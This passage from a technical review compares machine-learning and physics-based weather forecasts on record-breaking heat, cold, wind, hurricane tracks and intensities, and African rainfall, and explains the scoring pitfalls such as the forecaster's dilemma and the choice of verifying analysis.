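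Zhang and colleagues concluded that learned models extrapolate poorly. They think a network without physical equations in effect interpolates between past weather patterns, which softly caps its forecasts near the most extreme value in the training data. Zhang said in the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes* that the models behave "as if they had an implicit ceiling". The researchers expected learned ensembles to have similar problems because they are trained on the same reanalysis. Zhang's co-author Sebastian Engelke concluded in a Karlsruhe Institute of Technology press release (2026) that physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events.

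### Why a perfect forecast is too cool on record days

Suppose a perfect forecast gives tomorrow's temperature a normal distribution with a mean of 38 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C, and the local record is 41 °C. The record then has a 6.7% chance of falling. For a mean *μ*, a standard deviation *σ* and a record *u*, the average shortfall of the mean forecast on the days when the record does fall is

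$$E[Y \mid Y>u]-\mu=\sigma\,\frac{\varphi(z)}{1-\Phi(z)},\qquad z=\frac{u-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where *Y* is the temperature that occurs, *φ* the standard normal density and *Φ* its distribution function. Here *z* is 1.5 and the fraction is 1.94, so the mean forecast is on average 3.9 °C too low on record days. There is nothing wrong with the forecast. Over all days with the same outlook, its errors average zero, but picking out the record days removes the cooler days that would balance them.

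The shortfall also grows with the margin, averaging 4.7 °C on days above 42 °C and 5.6 °C on days above 43 °C. The increase is nearly linear, as in the results of Zhang and colleagues, even though this forecast has no ceiling. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that, for given forecast information, choosing more extreme outcomes can only increase the apparent underprediction or leave it unchanged.

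Conversely, someone who forecasts 42 °C every day will have a typical error of only 0.8 °C on the record days. Over all days, the typical error will be 4.5 °C, compared with 2 °C for the perfect mean forecast. Forecasters who are judged only on the days when disaster struck do best by always predicting disaster, a problem that Lerch and colleagues named the forecaster's dilemma in 2017.

The dilemma explains why a good forecast of the mean looks bad on record days, but it doesn't fully explain why HRES looks better. In the example, a single run of a perfect physics-based model is a random draw from the same distribution. On record days, such runs also average 38 °C, which is 3.9 °C too low. Their typical error is 4.4 °C, compared with 4.0 °C for the mean, because they also scatter around that average. For HRES to have smaller errors on record days, it must have some other advantage, such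 as better information, a tendency to forecast too many extremes, or a reference that favours it.

Wessel and colleagues found that HRES was warmer than the mean of the IFS ensemble in more than 80% of heat records. If HRES were like any other ensemble member, that figure should be around 50%. Its finer grid is probably part of the reason, because it matched the grid of the analysis they used for scoring.

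Because of this dilemma, Zhang and colleagues did not rely on record-day errors alone. They shifted each model's forecasts up or down by different amounts and counted, for each shift, how many records the model caught and how many of its record forecasts came true. This allows for a model whose only fault is that its forecasts are not extreme enough. When HRES and GraphCast caught the same share of records, more of HRES's record forecasts came true. They also compared errors when HRES and the operational version of GraphCast both forecast a record, a selection that doesn't depend on the outcome. HRES again had smaller errors, though there were far fewer cases.

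Van Velthoven and colleagues have some evidence that averaging matters more than a ceiling set by the training data. Such a ceiling should be about the same at every lead time, while a forecast of the mean becomes more cautious as uncertainty grows. In their data for 2020, GraphCast forecast 3,888 heat records two days ahead and 1,966 ten days ahead, while the count for HRES fell only from 5,489 to 4,874. But the number of cold records GraphCast forecast roughly doubled over the same range.

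### Misses and false alarms

The CRPS can concentrate on extremes without leaving out any days. The threshold-weighted CRPS counts only the part of the forecast distribution beyond a threshold *t*:

$$\mathrm{twCRPS}=\int_t^\infty\left(F(x)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le x\}\right)^2dx$$

Here *F*(*x*) is the forecast probability that the temperature will be at most *x*, and the other term is 1 if the observed temperature *y* is at most *x* and 0 otherwise. For an ensemble, this is the same as raising every forecast or observed temperature below the threshold to the threshold and then calculating the CRPS as usual.

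With a record of 41 °C, an ensemble with members at 37, 39, 42 and 44 °C becomes 41, 41, 42 and 44 °C:

| Temperature that occurs | Score of this ensemble | Score with all members below 41 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 43 °C | 0.875 | 2 |
| 39 °C | 0.375 | 0 |

The bolder ensemble does much better when the record is broken and slightly worse when it isn't. If these are the only two outcomes, its average is better only if the record is broken on more than a quarter of such days, so always forecasting disaster no longer guarantees a better score.

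In June 2026, Biegert and colleagues applied this weighting to the potential CRPS, which scores each single forecast after the best possible statistical correction. Using ERA5 for 2020, they scored forecasts of monthly records in pressure, temperature, wind and daily rain. GraphCast beat HRES for every variable, record type and lead time from one to ten days.

If forecasters applied this correction in advance and fitted it to the same archive that defines the record, it would give a new record zero probability. It assigns probability only to outcomes in the data used to fit it, and none of those exceeds the record. Biegert and colleagues point out that all models then get the same score, equal to the margin by which the record was broken. To predict records, forecasters need a method that can assign probability beyond past observations, as EMOS does with its normal distribution.

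Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) then tested the same forecasts under several scores in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* They used the operational versions of GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Aurora, with 708 starting times in 2022. All the models started from ECMWF's operational analysis, which was also the reference for scoring. The table combines lead times from one to ten days. "Forecast per record" is the number of records a model forecast for each one that occurred.

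| Model | Heat records missed | False alarms among heat forecasts | Forecast per heat record | Wind records missed | False alarms among wind forecasts | Forecast per wind record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 | 62% | 62% | 0.99 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 | 91% | 68% | 0.27 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 | 90% | 36% | 0.15 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 | 96% | 76% | 0.18 |

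HRES forecast about 50% more heat records than occurred, so part of its success on record days comes from over-forecasting. Over-forecasting can't explain its lead on wind, because it forecast almost exactly the right number of wind records. The learned models forecast too few records, but GraphCast still forecast 60% as many heat records as occurred, which strongly suggests that its heat forecasts are held down near previous records but not strictly capped at them.

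When the researchers counted only errors on record days, HRES was generally the best, as Zhang and colleagues had found. They also used a threshold-weighted squared error, which covers all days. If the record is 41 °C, a forecast of 40 °C when 42 °C occurs has a penalty of 1, but a forecast of 42 °C when 40 °C occurs has a penalty of 3, although both are wrong by 2 °C. The mean of the possible outcomes is still the forecast that scores best on average, so this measure favours caution. At longer lead times, HRES had the worst score and Aurora generally had the best.

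On the weighted potential CRPS, which removes most of these differences in boldness, HRES was best at short lead times. Aurora and GraphCast did better than HRES on cold records at medium and long lead times, and Aurora was best on heat at day ten. The researchers also split the squared-error score into a part for information and a part for calibration. The models' forecasts contained roughly the same information about coming records, though Pangu-Weather's contained somewhat less, and they differed mainly in calibration.

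Errors on record-breaking days don't prove that machine-learning models can't extrapolate. But the practical warning from Zhang and colleagues still applies to anyone who takes a single machine-learning forecast at face value, because it would have missed about seven in ten heat records and nine in ten wind records in 2022.

Which mistake is worse depends on the user. In the 38 °C example, the chance of record heat is 6.7%, so a city should open cooling centres if doing so costs less than 6.7% of the harm they would prevent in record heat. The city can't get that probability from the mean forecast, which is 3 °C below the record, so an ensemble is more useful to it than any single forecast.

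### Records that fall outside the ensemble

Wessel and colleagues tested learned ensembles on heat records over land in 2022, up to five days ahead. The observed temperature was higher than every ensemble member's forecast for 39–45% of records with the raw IFS ensemble, 11–21% with WeatherGen and 9–17% with WeatherNext 2. Correction with EMOS reduced this to 9–16% for the IFS ensemble.

These percentages also cover only record days, so even a perfect ensemble would score above zero. In the 38 °C example, the temperature is above every member of a perfect 50-member ensemble on 28% of record days. With 64 members, as in WeatherNext 2, the figure is 23%. Ensemble size therefore explains some of WeatherNext 2's advantage over the 50-member IFS ensemble, but not most of it, because the corrected IFS forecasts had only 51 members and missed as few records as WeatherNext 2.

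The Brier score is a better test because it covers every day. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability of a record and the outcome, counted as 1 if the record is broken and 0 if it isn't. For forecasts three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 was 24% better than the raw IFS ensemble, WeatherGen 21% and the corrected IFS 14%. The order was the same under the threshold-weighted CRPS, which also accounts for how much a record is broken by.

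Good scores don't guarantee that users can trust the stated chance of a record, so Wessel and colleagues also checked tail calibration, which sets two conditions. Records should occur as often as the forecast probabilities imply, and when a record does fall, the margins should match the forecast too. With *F* the forecast distribution and *t* the record, the conditions are

$$P(Y>t)=E[1-F(t)]$$

and, for days on which the record falls,

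$$\frac{F(Y)-F(t)}{1-F(t)}\ \text{is uniform between 0 and 1}.$$

In the 38 °C example, the second condition means that half of the days above 41 °C should also be above 41.7 °C.

Heat records occurred 1.48 times as often as the raw IFS ensemble predicted three days ahead. For WeatherNext 2 the ratio was 0.97, almost exactly right, and WeatherGen was nearly as well calibrated. For the corrected IFS it was 0.72, which means it predicted so many of the records partly because it overestimated their chances in general. Wessel and colleagues suspect that its normal distribution puts too much probability on record temperatures. The learned ensembles were also about right on the margins by which records were broken. These forecasts were for midnight UTC, which is night over most land, and the raw IFS was much better calibrated by day.

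For London's heat on 19 July 2022, for example, all the ensembles gave similar forecasts four and a half days ahead. By 36 hours ahead, and still at 12 hours, every IFS member was below the temperature that the analysis later showed. The learned ensembles, especially WeatherGen, still gave a substantial chance of temperatures near that value.

Weather stations offer a harder test than grid cells, which smooth out local peaks. Wessel and colleagues used 5,778 stations, each with its own records. WeatherNext 2's Brier score was 10% better than that of the raw IFS at three days and 19% better at three and a half days. But about half of the station records lay above every member of the learned ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the IFS.

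### Deeper records, and wind

Most records fall by a small margin, so an ensemble that forecasts them well could still fail in an exceptional heatwave. Van Velthoven and colleagues therefore raised the threshold beyond the record in steps scaled to the year-to-year standard deviation of that month's extreme. If the hottest July temperature at a place has a standard deviation of 1.5 °C and the record is 41 °C, a depth of 2 (two standard deviations beyond the record) corresponds to 44 °C.

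Four learned ensembles (WeatherNext 2, ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and GenCast-mini, a small version of GenCast) forecast record heat over land in 2022 better than the raw IFS ensemble. The comparison used a 1.5-degree grid and records from ERA5 for 1979–2021. Two days ahead, the learned ensembles' threshold-weighted CRPS for heat records was 18–34% better at the record itself and 55–62% better at a depth of 2. Ten days ahead, it was 2–10% better at the record itself and 26–46% better at a depth of 2. The learned ensembles also did better on cold records in nearly every comparison.

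These heat figures are weak evidence that the learned ensembles can forecast heat far beyond the record. Only 28 combinations of grid cell and time reached a depth of 2, and some probably belonged to the same heatwave. The raw IFS ensemble's probabilities implied about eight times as many, so much of the learned ensembles' lead came from giving little probability to extreme heat that never happened. Avoiding such false alarms is a real part of forecasting rare events, but in the 28 cases that did occur, WeatherNext 2's ordinary CRPS was 18% worse than that of the IFS. The thresholds may also have put the IFS at a disadvantage, because they came from ERA5, whose climate differs slightly from that of the current IFS.

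The evidence on cold is more direct. In the 203 cases at a depth of 2, where temperatures fell well below the local record, WeatherNext 2 forecast better than the IFS ensemble two days ahead. Its average threshold-weighted score was 0.38 °C, about half the IFS ensemble's 0.74 °C.

For wind, the advantage was smaller and less robust. Two days ahead, ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 were 16–19% better than the IFS at the record threshold, while GenCast-mini was 29% worse. Ten days ahead and at a depth of 2, U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 were about 5% worse than the IFS, and only ArchesWeatherGen was still better. WeatherNext 2's forecasts at that range implied more than five times as many such winds as occurred, whereas a ceiling would have produced too few.

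Average skill was a poor predictor of these results. ArchesWeatherGen's wind forecasts two days ahead had a CRPS almost 20% worse than the IFS ensemble's over all days, yet the model had the largest advantage of the four on wind records.

### Two analyses, two sets of records

A record in one analysis may not be a record in another. For 2022, Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records over land in ERA5 and 795,818 in ECMWF's operational analysis, but only 317,268 appeared in both. The operational analysis used a 9 km grid and a newer version of the IFS, so it showed more of the heat in valleys and along coasts. Its values can therefore exceed an old ERA5 record even if the weather was not exceptional.

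In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues scored HRES against its own analysis and the learned models against ERA5, as is common practice. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid. They kept the same ERA5 records and changed only the analysis used to measure the errors. The table gives the root-mean-square errors of forecasts made two days ahead.

| Records in ERA5 | HRES against ERA5 | GraphCast against ERA5 | HRES against the operational analysis | GraphCast against the operational analysis |
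|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 2.27 °C | 1.42 °C | 0.87 °C | 1.40 °C |
| Cold | 2.51 °C | 2.00 °C | 1.25 °C | 1.69 °C |
| Wind | 1.35 m/s | 1.59 m/s | 1.16 m/s | 1.51 m/s |

For temperature, each model has the smaller error when forecasts are scored against the analysis it started from. This holds for Pangu-Weather and FuXi as well as GraphCast. For heat, the ranking also reverses when the comparison is limited to cases where a learned model and HRES both forecast a record, the selection Zhang and colleagues used to avoid the forecaster's dilemma. The same reversal appears in errors averaged over all days, so it has little to do with extremes as such.

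Zhang and colleagues tried to rule out this problem by also scoring operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather against the operational analysis, and HRES still won. GraphCast's developers had even fine-tuned its operational version on such analyses, including those for the test year, 2020. But the records still came from ERA5. In 2020, 338,235 winds in the operational analysis exceeded those records, over six times as many as in ERA5, probably because winds are stronger on the operational analysis's finer grid. A model with that grid has an advantage in forecasting such winds.

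HRES remains more accurate on observed wind records whichever analysis defines the records or measures the errors, so wind is the strongest evidence against single learned forecasts. Strong winds often occur in narrow bands, which a forecast of the mean blurs, so here too the result doesn't necessarily mean that the learned models fail to extrapolate.

The scores of learned ensembles also depend on which dataset they are verified against. WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, which had trained on operational analyses, lost most of their advantage on heat records when verified against ERA5, and the IFS had a better Brier score at midnight UTC. In Wessel and colleagues' tests on 2020, a version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 was clearly better than the IFS against ERA5 but the worst of all the models against the operational analysis.

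Where results conflict, station measurements are the most useful evidence, because neither learned ensemble was trained directly on them. Judged against stations, the learned ensembles do better on heat records. None of these studies made a comparable station check for wind records.

### Training without the extremes

A local record can still fall within the range of a model's training data. A record February temperature may be normal for the same place in April, or for February a few hundred kilometres further south, and a global model's training data include examples of both. Van Velthoven and colleagues note that the atmosphere can also be in an unfamiliar state without breaking any record. Accurate forecasts of local records are therefore only indirect evidence that a model can extrapolate.

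A more direct test is to retrain a model without the extremes in its training data and see whether it can still forecast them. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues did this with FourCastNet and tropical cyclones in a 2025 paper about "gray swans", events that are possible but too rare to appear in the training data. According to Zhang and colleagues, the model forecast tropical cyclones much better when its training data included them. Hassanzadeh and colleagues count the inability to forecast gray swans among the known failures of learned models.

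However, GraphCast forecast the 2024 rain over Dubai well, even though it was unprecedented there. Another paper by Sun and colleagues distinguishes extrapolation from translocation, in which a model applies what it has learned in one region to another. Zhang and colleagues accept that learned models may be able to forecast a new event if it resembles past extremes elsewhere.

Translocation, in which a model applies what it learned from extremes in one place to another, could explain why learned ensembles do well on local heat records while FourCastNet did poorly on cyclones unlike any in its training data. London had not reached 40 °C before 2022, but many other places had. If this explanation is right, the greatest risk is in events with no close counterpart anywhere in the record, which a test based on local records would mostly miss. FourCastNet, however, is an early model that makes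 single forecasts, and its difficulty with cyclones may not carry over to heat or to today's ensembles.

### What would settle the dispute

Most of the ensemble results come from 2022, with a few from 2020, and single forecasts have been tested on record-breaking events only for 2018, 2020 and 2022, so one large heatwave can shape the result for a whole region. The ensemble tests also used the IFS ensemble from before its 2023 upgrade to a 9 km grid. The finer grid should help most with local extremes, so the IFS ensemble's disadvantage may be smaller now.

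The studies also cover few kinds of weather. Wessel and colleagues looked only at heat, and most of the others looked at temperature and wind. Only Biegert and colleagues included rain, and they scored potential skill from single forecasts. The tests use wind values for a grid cell at a fixed hour, and none includes gusts, which bring down trees and power lines.

To find out whether learned models have a ceiling, developers would need to train two copies of a modern ensemble, one on all the data and one without the most extreme heat anywhere in the world. If they removed only one region's extremes, the model could still draw on similar extremes elsewhere (translocation). If both copies gave similar chances to the withheld heatwaves, that would be strong evidence against a ceiling. If the second copy gave them almost no chance, Zhang and colleagues would be right about extrapolation, even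 if today's models do well on most local records. The same experiment with windstorms matters at least as much, because learned forecasts have the most trouble with wind. Zhang and colleagues also propose adding simulated extremes from climate models to the training data. If that improved forecasts of real records the model had not seen, it would suggest that a shortage of examples had limited the model.

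Weather services also need to know whether learned ensembles add anything to the physics-based ensemble they run today. To find out, they would need several years of forecasts from the current IFS ensemble and the learned ones, with the same statistical correction applied to both, scored at stations not used in training. They would have to include every day in the scores and check tail calibration separately. Until someone has done this for gusts and heavy rain, the good results on heat are a weak reason to rely on a learned ensemble alone for storm warnings.

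## Hurricane tracks, tropical rainfall and other specific uses

Bonavita expected learned forecasts to be most useful where large weather systems determine the outcome, physics-based models have systematic errors and the user doesn't need physically consistent fields. Hurricanes are a good test of this because people mostly want to know their path and strength, and large weather systems determine the path much more than the strength.

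### Why the track is easier than the intensity

A hurricane drifts with the winds around it, which belong to weather systems a thousand kilometres or more across. If those winds carry it at 5 m/s, it covers about 430 km a day. An error of 0.5 m/s in the steering wind, always in the same direction, puts the storm 130 km from its forecast position after three days. A model doesn't need a realistic core to get this right. Its hurricane can be far too weak and still end up in nearly the right place. (The two aren't fully separate, because strong storms reach higher than weak ones and feel the wind at more levels.)

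A storm's intensity is its highest wind speed 10 m above the surface, averaged over one minute. The strongest winds blow in a ring of thunderstorms around the eye, often only 20 to 50 km from the centre. On a grid with points 28 km apart, the ring may cover only a few points. The ring can also change within hours. If the maximum wind rises by at least 30 knots (56 km/h) in a day, forecasters call it rapid intensification.

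The same split between track and intensity appears outside the tropics. Dacre (2026) found that learned models predict the tracks of midlatitude storms about as well as physics-based models do, but underestimate how deep the low pressure gets and how strong the peak winds are.

### Track errors in 2025

The best figures on hurricanes come from the US National Hurricane Center (NHC), which issues the official forecasts for the Atlantic and the eastern North Pacific. After each season, it compares all forecasts with the "best track", its final reconstruction of each storm's position and strength. *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives the results for the first season in which NHC forecasters used learned models in real time.

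The NHC publishes each forecast three hours after its nominal starting time, before the big models finish running. Forecasters therefore shift a model's previous run, usually six hours old, so that the storm starts with its observed position and strength. The model figures below are for these shifted runs. "DeepMind" is the mean of an ensemble from Google DeepMind's cyclone model, and GFS is NOAA's physics-based global model.

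| Average track error | Atlantic, 1 day | Atlantic, 3 days | Atlantic, 5 days | Eastern Pacific, 1 day | Eastern Pacific, 3 days | Eastern Pacific, 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 49 km | 123 km | 321 km | 51 km | 84 km | 162 km |
| NHC official forecast | 58 km | 151 km | 312 km | 51 km | 97 km | 207 km |
| ECMWF (physics-based) | 70 km | 190 km | 323 km | 65 km | 131 km | 252 km |
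| GFS | 85 km | 238 km | 671 km | 56 km | 145 km | 295 km |

At three days, the error of DeepMind's model was 18% smaller than the official forecast's in the Atlantic and 14% smaller in the eastern Pacific. At five days, it was 22% smaller in the eastern Pacific but slightly larger in the Atlantic. The five-day figures come from only 59 Atlantic and 49 Pacific forecasts, and forecasts for the same storm made six hours apart tend to have similar errors. The model also wasn't available at the start of the season, so the comparison omits the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the Pacific.

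The official forecast isn't an independent competitor either, because the people who wrote it could see DeepMind's.

Comparing an ensemble mean with single physics-based runs favours DeepMind, as Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, the paper on DeepMind's model. In the NHC figures for the Atlantic at three days, the mean of the GFS ensemble had an error of 186 km, against 238 km for the single GFS run. Averaging reduced the error substantially, but DeepMind's error of 123 km was still a third lower than that of the GFS ensemble mean.

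Tracks therefore meet Bonavita's first condition. They also meet the third, because a track is a list of positions, and someone planning an evacuation doesn't care whether the winds 500 km from the storm match the pressure field.

### Intensity errors in 2025

Bonavita's conditions suggest that a learned model should have forecast storm intensity poorly. The table adds the two versions of HAFS, NOAA's physics-based hurricane model, which follows each storm with a grid spacing of about 2 km. The baseline is a statistical forecast that uses only the storm's recent behaviour and the record of past storms.

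| Average error in maximum wind (knots) | Atlantic, 1 day | Atlantic, 3 days | Atlantic, 5 days | Eastern Pacific, 1 day | Eastern Pacific, 3 days | Eastern Pacific, 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 9.4 | 14.6 | 21.9 | 8.6 | 12.9 | 16.7 |
| NHC official forecast | 9.3 | 14.6 | 20.4 | 7.9 | 10.5 | 14.2 |
| HAFS-A | 10.7 | 16.2 | 21.8 | 10.6 | 13.8 | 12.0 |
| HAFS-B | 10.3 | 17.5 | 20.9 | 9.7 | 12.0 | 15.7 |
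| ECMWF (physics-based) | 14.8 | 29.6 | 35.3 | 12.6 | 20.3 | 26.0 |
| Baseline | 13.7 | 31.0 | 37.3 | 11.7 | 19.3 | 24.3 |

The NHC measures skill as the percentage by which a forecast reduces the baseline's error:

$$s = 100\,\frac{e_b-e_f}{e_b},$$

where *e*<sub>b</sub> is the error of the baseline and *e*<sub>f</sub> that of the forecast. In the Atlantic at three days, DeepMind's skill was 53%. ECMWF's physics-based model managed 5%, and at one day it was worse than the baseline. Weak hurricanes are thus a problem of global models in general, including those that solve the equations.

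Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) claims an average gain of more than a day in lead time for forecasts of track, intensity and the extent of strong winds, based on storms from 2023 and 2024. The NHC's Atlantic figures for 2025 roughly support this. DeepMind's three-day track error was about the same as ECMWF's at two days, and its three-day intensity error was a little smaller than that of either HAFS version at two days. The gain in track was even larger in the eastern Pacific, but DeepMind had no such advantage in intensity there, and at least one version of HAFS was better from 60 hours onwards.

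DeepMind calls it an open research question how a model with a 28 km grid can compete with one that resolves the eyewall. Part of the answer may be that a storm's surroundings affect whether it strengthens. Warm water supplies energy, while dry air or winds that change sharply with height limit strengthening, and a coarse global model can represent all of these. SHIPS, an old statistical scheme based on regression on such surroundings, had an Atlantic intensity error of 11.1 knots at one day and 23.0 at three. That is clearly better than ECMWF's model, even though SHIPS doesn't simulate a storm's core. So some of the predictability of intensity comes from large-scale conditions, and Bonavita's first condition is less of an obstacle than it looks.

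The Atlantic season was also unusually hard to forecast. It had three hurricanes of Category 5, the highest class, and 23 episodes of rapid intensification. Errors in the official intensity forecasts beyond two days were 40–50% above the average of the previous five years.

One of the three was Melissa, which struck Jamaica on 28 October 2025. According to NOAA, the official forecast four days before landfall predicted that a major hurricane would cross western Jamaica, and it was only 20 km off. DeepMind's track forecasts for Melissa were as good as the official ones or slightly better, and much more accurate than those of any other single model. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett says the learned models settled early on the likely track and intensity. He also warns against judging a tool by one storm, and the traditional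 models did better in other cases.

### Training on storm records

DeepMind's result depends on a kind of training that most learned weather models lack. A tracking program gets a hurricane forecast from a general model such as AIFS by searching the forecast maps for a deep low and taking the strongest wind nearby. If a hurricane has winds of 120 knots but the reanalysis shows only 70 because its grid is coarse (invented figures), a general model that has learned the reanalysis perfectly will forecast 70.

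DeepMind's cyclone model also learns from IBTrACS, a worldwide archive of best tracks for nearly 5,000 storms. For each storm, it predicts the position, maximum wind, central pressure and how far winds of 34, 50 and 64 knots extend in each of four directions. It outputs these values separately from the gridded weather fields. If a pattern with 70-knot winds on the grid usually corresponds to 120 knots in the archive, the model can learn to forecast 120 knots.

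Alet and colleagues trained the model in six stages. In the first two, it learned only the weather in ERA5, on a one-degree grid. From the third stage on, the training also scored its storm values. The final stage switched from ERA5 to ECMWF's operational analyses and trained on chains of up to eight six-hour steps. The model never receives a storm's recorded intensity as input, so it has to infer the intensity from the large-scale fields.

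The model is a version of FGN, so it is trained on the CRPS, which, unlike squared error, doesn't reward weakening an uncertain storm. ECMWF's *Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts* compares versions of AIFS on storms from 2022 to 2024. The version trained on chains of steps, like the operational model, predicted tracks much better but made storms far too weak. A version with the same kind of fine-tuning but no chains kept most of the improvement in track. Its intensity errors were similar to those of the IFS, and smaller beyond 36 hours. Training on chains therefore helps AIFS predict a storm's path several days ahead, but it also causes much of the weakening.

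Another remedy is to correct the model's output without changing the model. Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, did this for AIFS Single. They trained the correction on storms from 2016 to 2024, with extra weight on rapid intensification, and tested it on those from 2025. *AIFS-TC* (2026), the paper on the method, describes five sets of decision trees that use 112 quantities derived mainly from the forecast, and five neural networks that use the three-dimensional fields around the storm. The final correction is a weighted sum of 60% of the trees' average and 40% of the networks' average.

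| AIFS Single, storms of 2025 | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Average bias in maximum wind | −29 knots | −2 knots |
| Average error | about 33 knots | about 11 knots |
| Average error in rapid intensification | about 70 knots | about 23 knots |

The 33 knots is calculated from the statement that the correction cut the error by roughly a factor of three. The raw error was only slightly larger than the bias, which means that AIFS predicted storms that were too weak in nearly every forecast. Such a regular error is easy to correct. After correction, AIFS did about as well as DeepMind's model worldwide and about as well as the official forecasts in the North Atlantic and eastern Pacific.

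This strongly supports post-processing learned forecasts. Much of the information needed to predict intensity was already in the AIFS forecast, even though its storms were far too weak. But the correction doesn't use satellite images or data on the heat stored in the ocean, and like every other system in the comparison, it still underestimates the peak of some rapidly intensifying storms. As of August 2026, ECMWF had not yet put it into real-time service.

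The correction also changes only the maximum wind and central pressure, leaving the weather map unchanged. A wave model that reads the AIFS wind field would still get the weak storm. Some storm-surge models avoid this problem because they construct their own wind field from a storm's position, size and central pressure, so they can use accurate values even if these don't match the map.

### The 2026 season and Hurricane Isaias

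Figures for 2026 are preliminary because the NHC has not yet published its verification for the year. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports numbers compiled by James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief and a co-author of the paper on DeepMind's model. Up to 6 September, DeepMind's five-day track errors were as much as 30% smaller than those of the official forecast, across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. Its intensity forecasts were about as accurate as the official ones. The best intensity forecasts came from HCCA, a weighted blend of models that corrects each one for its recent errors.

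The 30% may partly reflect where the storms were. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) counts only ten named storms in the Atlantic, one of which became a hurricane. *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over* (Commander, 2026) reports 20 named storms and ten hurricanes in the eastern Pacific. DeepMind already had a 22% lead at five days in the eastern Pacific in 2025, when it had no lead in the Atlantic.

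The one Atlantic hurricane, Isaias, came ashore near Destin in the Florida Panhandle on 9 October 2026 as a Category 2 storm. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that conventional models first forecast a track towards south-eastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model pointed to the western Panhandle from the start. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) adds that the physics-based models also favoured a weaker and slower storm. Their ensembles predicted landfall at least 24 hours too late, whereas DeepMind's model, three days ahead, predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours. Panhandle residents who relied on the physics-based forecast would have expected the storm to hit elsewhere and thought they had an extra day to prepare.

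Lowry's comparison comes from HurriLab, a weather company, which scored the ensembles with the energy score:

$$ES = E\lVert x-y\rVert-\tfrac12 E\lVert x-x'\rVert.$$

This is the CRPS for positions on a map. *y* is where the storm went, *x* and *x*′ are the positions in two randomly chosen members, and the bars stand for distance. If half the members put the landfall in the right place and half 300 km to the west, the average distance from the truth and the average distance between members are both 150 km, and the score is 75 km. If every member were 150 km too far west, the score would be 150 km. Lower scores are better, so an ensemble that gives the true outcome a fair chance ranks above one that is confidently wrong. HurriLab used a version that adjusts for the number of members.

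All versions of DeepMind's model predicted the track best, followed by ECMWF's and NOAA's learned ensembles, which both beat their physics-based counterparts by a wide margin. The physics-based ensembles' average track errors were more than twice the five-year average. ECMWF's and NOAA's learned systems are general weather models, so predicting this track didn't require special training on storm records. The results suggest that the physics-based models shared a systematic error, which is Bonavita's second condition, but one storm isn't enough to establish that.

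HurriLab isn't entirely neutral, because its founder, Wallace Hogsett, led the introduction of learned models at the NHC and is another co-author of the DeepMind paper. The NHC's director, Michael Brennan, agrees in Meszaros's report that DeepMind did best on the track of Isaias, but says it forecast the storm's intensity less well than the NHC did.

Forecasters also want successive forecasts to agree. In the days before Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's track errors were much lower than anyone else's, but at first its forecasts shifted far more from one to the next than the NHC's did. Lowry explains that the NHC knowingly gives up some accuracy to avoid such shifts, because an evacuation is hard to reverse if the next forecast swings back six hours later.

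For the 2026 season, DeepMind increased its ensemble from 50 members to 1,000. If a storm has a 1% chance of intensifying explosively before landfall, then about 60% of the time no member of a perfect 50-member ensemble will show it. In a perfect ensemble of 1,000, about ten members should show it. A larger ensemble doesn't correct the model if it gives such outcomes the wrong probability.

### Rain over Africa

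Tropical rain fits Bonavita's conditions less clearly. Physics-based models make large systematic errors in predicting it, which favours learned models. But much of the rain falls from groups of thunderstorms that no global model resolves, and ERA5, which the learned models train on, has known errors in African rainfall because the continent has few observations.

Nath and colleagues compared forecasts from GraphCast, GenCast and FGN with those from the IFS ensemble, up to nine days ahead. They checked the forecasts against three rainfall estimates, IMERG, RFEv2 and CHIRPS, which combine satellite and rain-gauge data in different ways. They applied the same statistical correction to each forecast, fitting it separately for each climate zone.

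Nath and colleagues base their main results on scores after correction, because a raw forecast that scores worse than climatology can beat it once corrected. GraphCast, which makes a single forecast, scored nearly as well after correction as the FGN ensemble, though FGN was better at longer lead times.

In wet areas, meaning those with an average of at least 1 mm of rain a day in the month concerned, the learned models beat the IFS on all three estimates. The gain varied a lot by region. These are the figures for GraphCast and FGN against IMERG in 2024 and 2025:

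| Region and season | Gain over the IFS |
|---|---|
| Congo Basin, all seasons | 3–5% at all lead times |
| Eastern and southern Africa, October to May | 7–10% at best |
| Around Cameroon and Gabon, June to September | over 15% at one day, then 2–5% |

ECMWF's ensemble already had its 9 km grid in those years, so an outdated IFS doesn't explain the gains.

The pattern fits Bonavita's first condition fairly well. Along the East African coast, where year-end rainfall depends strongly on winds over the equatorial Indian Ocean, the gain remained significant at every lead time. In West Africa, where clusters of thunderstorms bring much of the monsoon rain, the gain shrank quickly after the first day. June to September was the worst season for every model. The corrected IFS forecasts were no better than climatology after five to seven days, while the learned models stayed better than climatology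 for about seven days against two of the rainfall estimates and longer against IMERG.

The learned models' advantage shrank over higher ground, and above 2,000 m they had no clear lead. The IFS's finer grid probably helps there, since mountains force air to rise in places that a 25 km grid smooths over.

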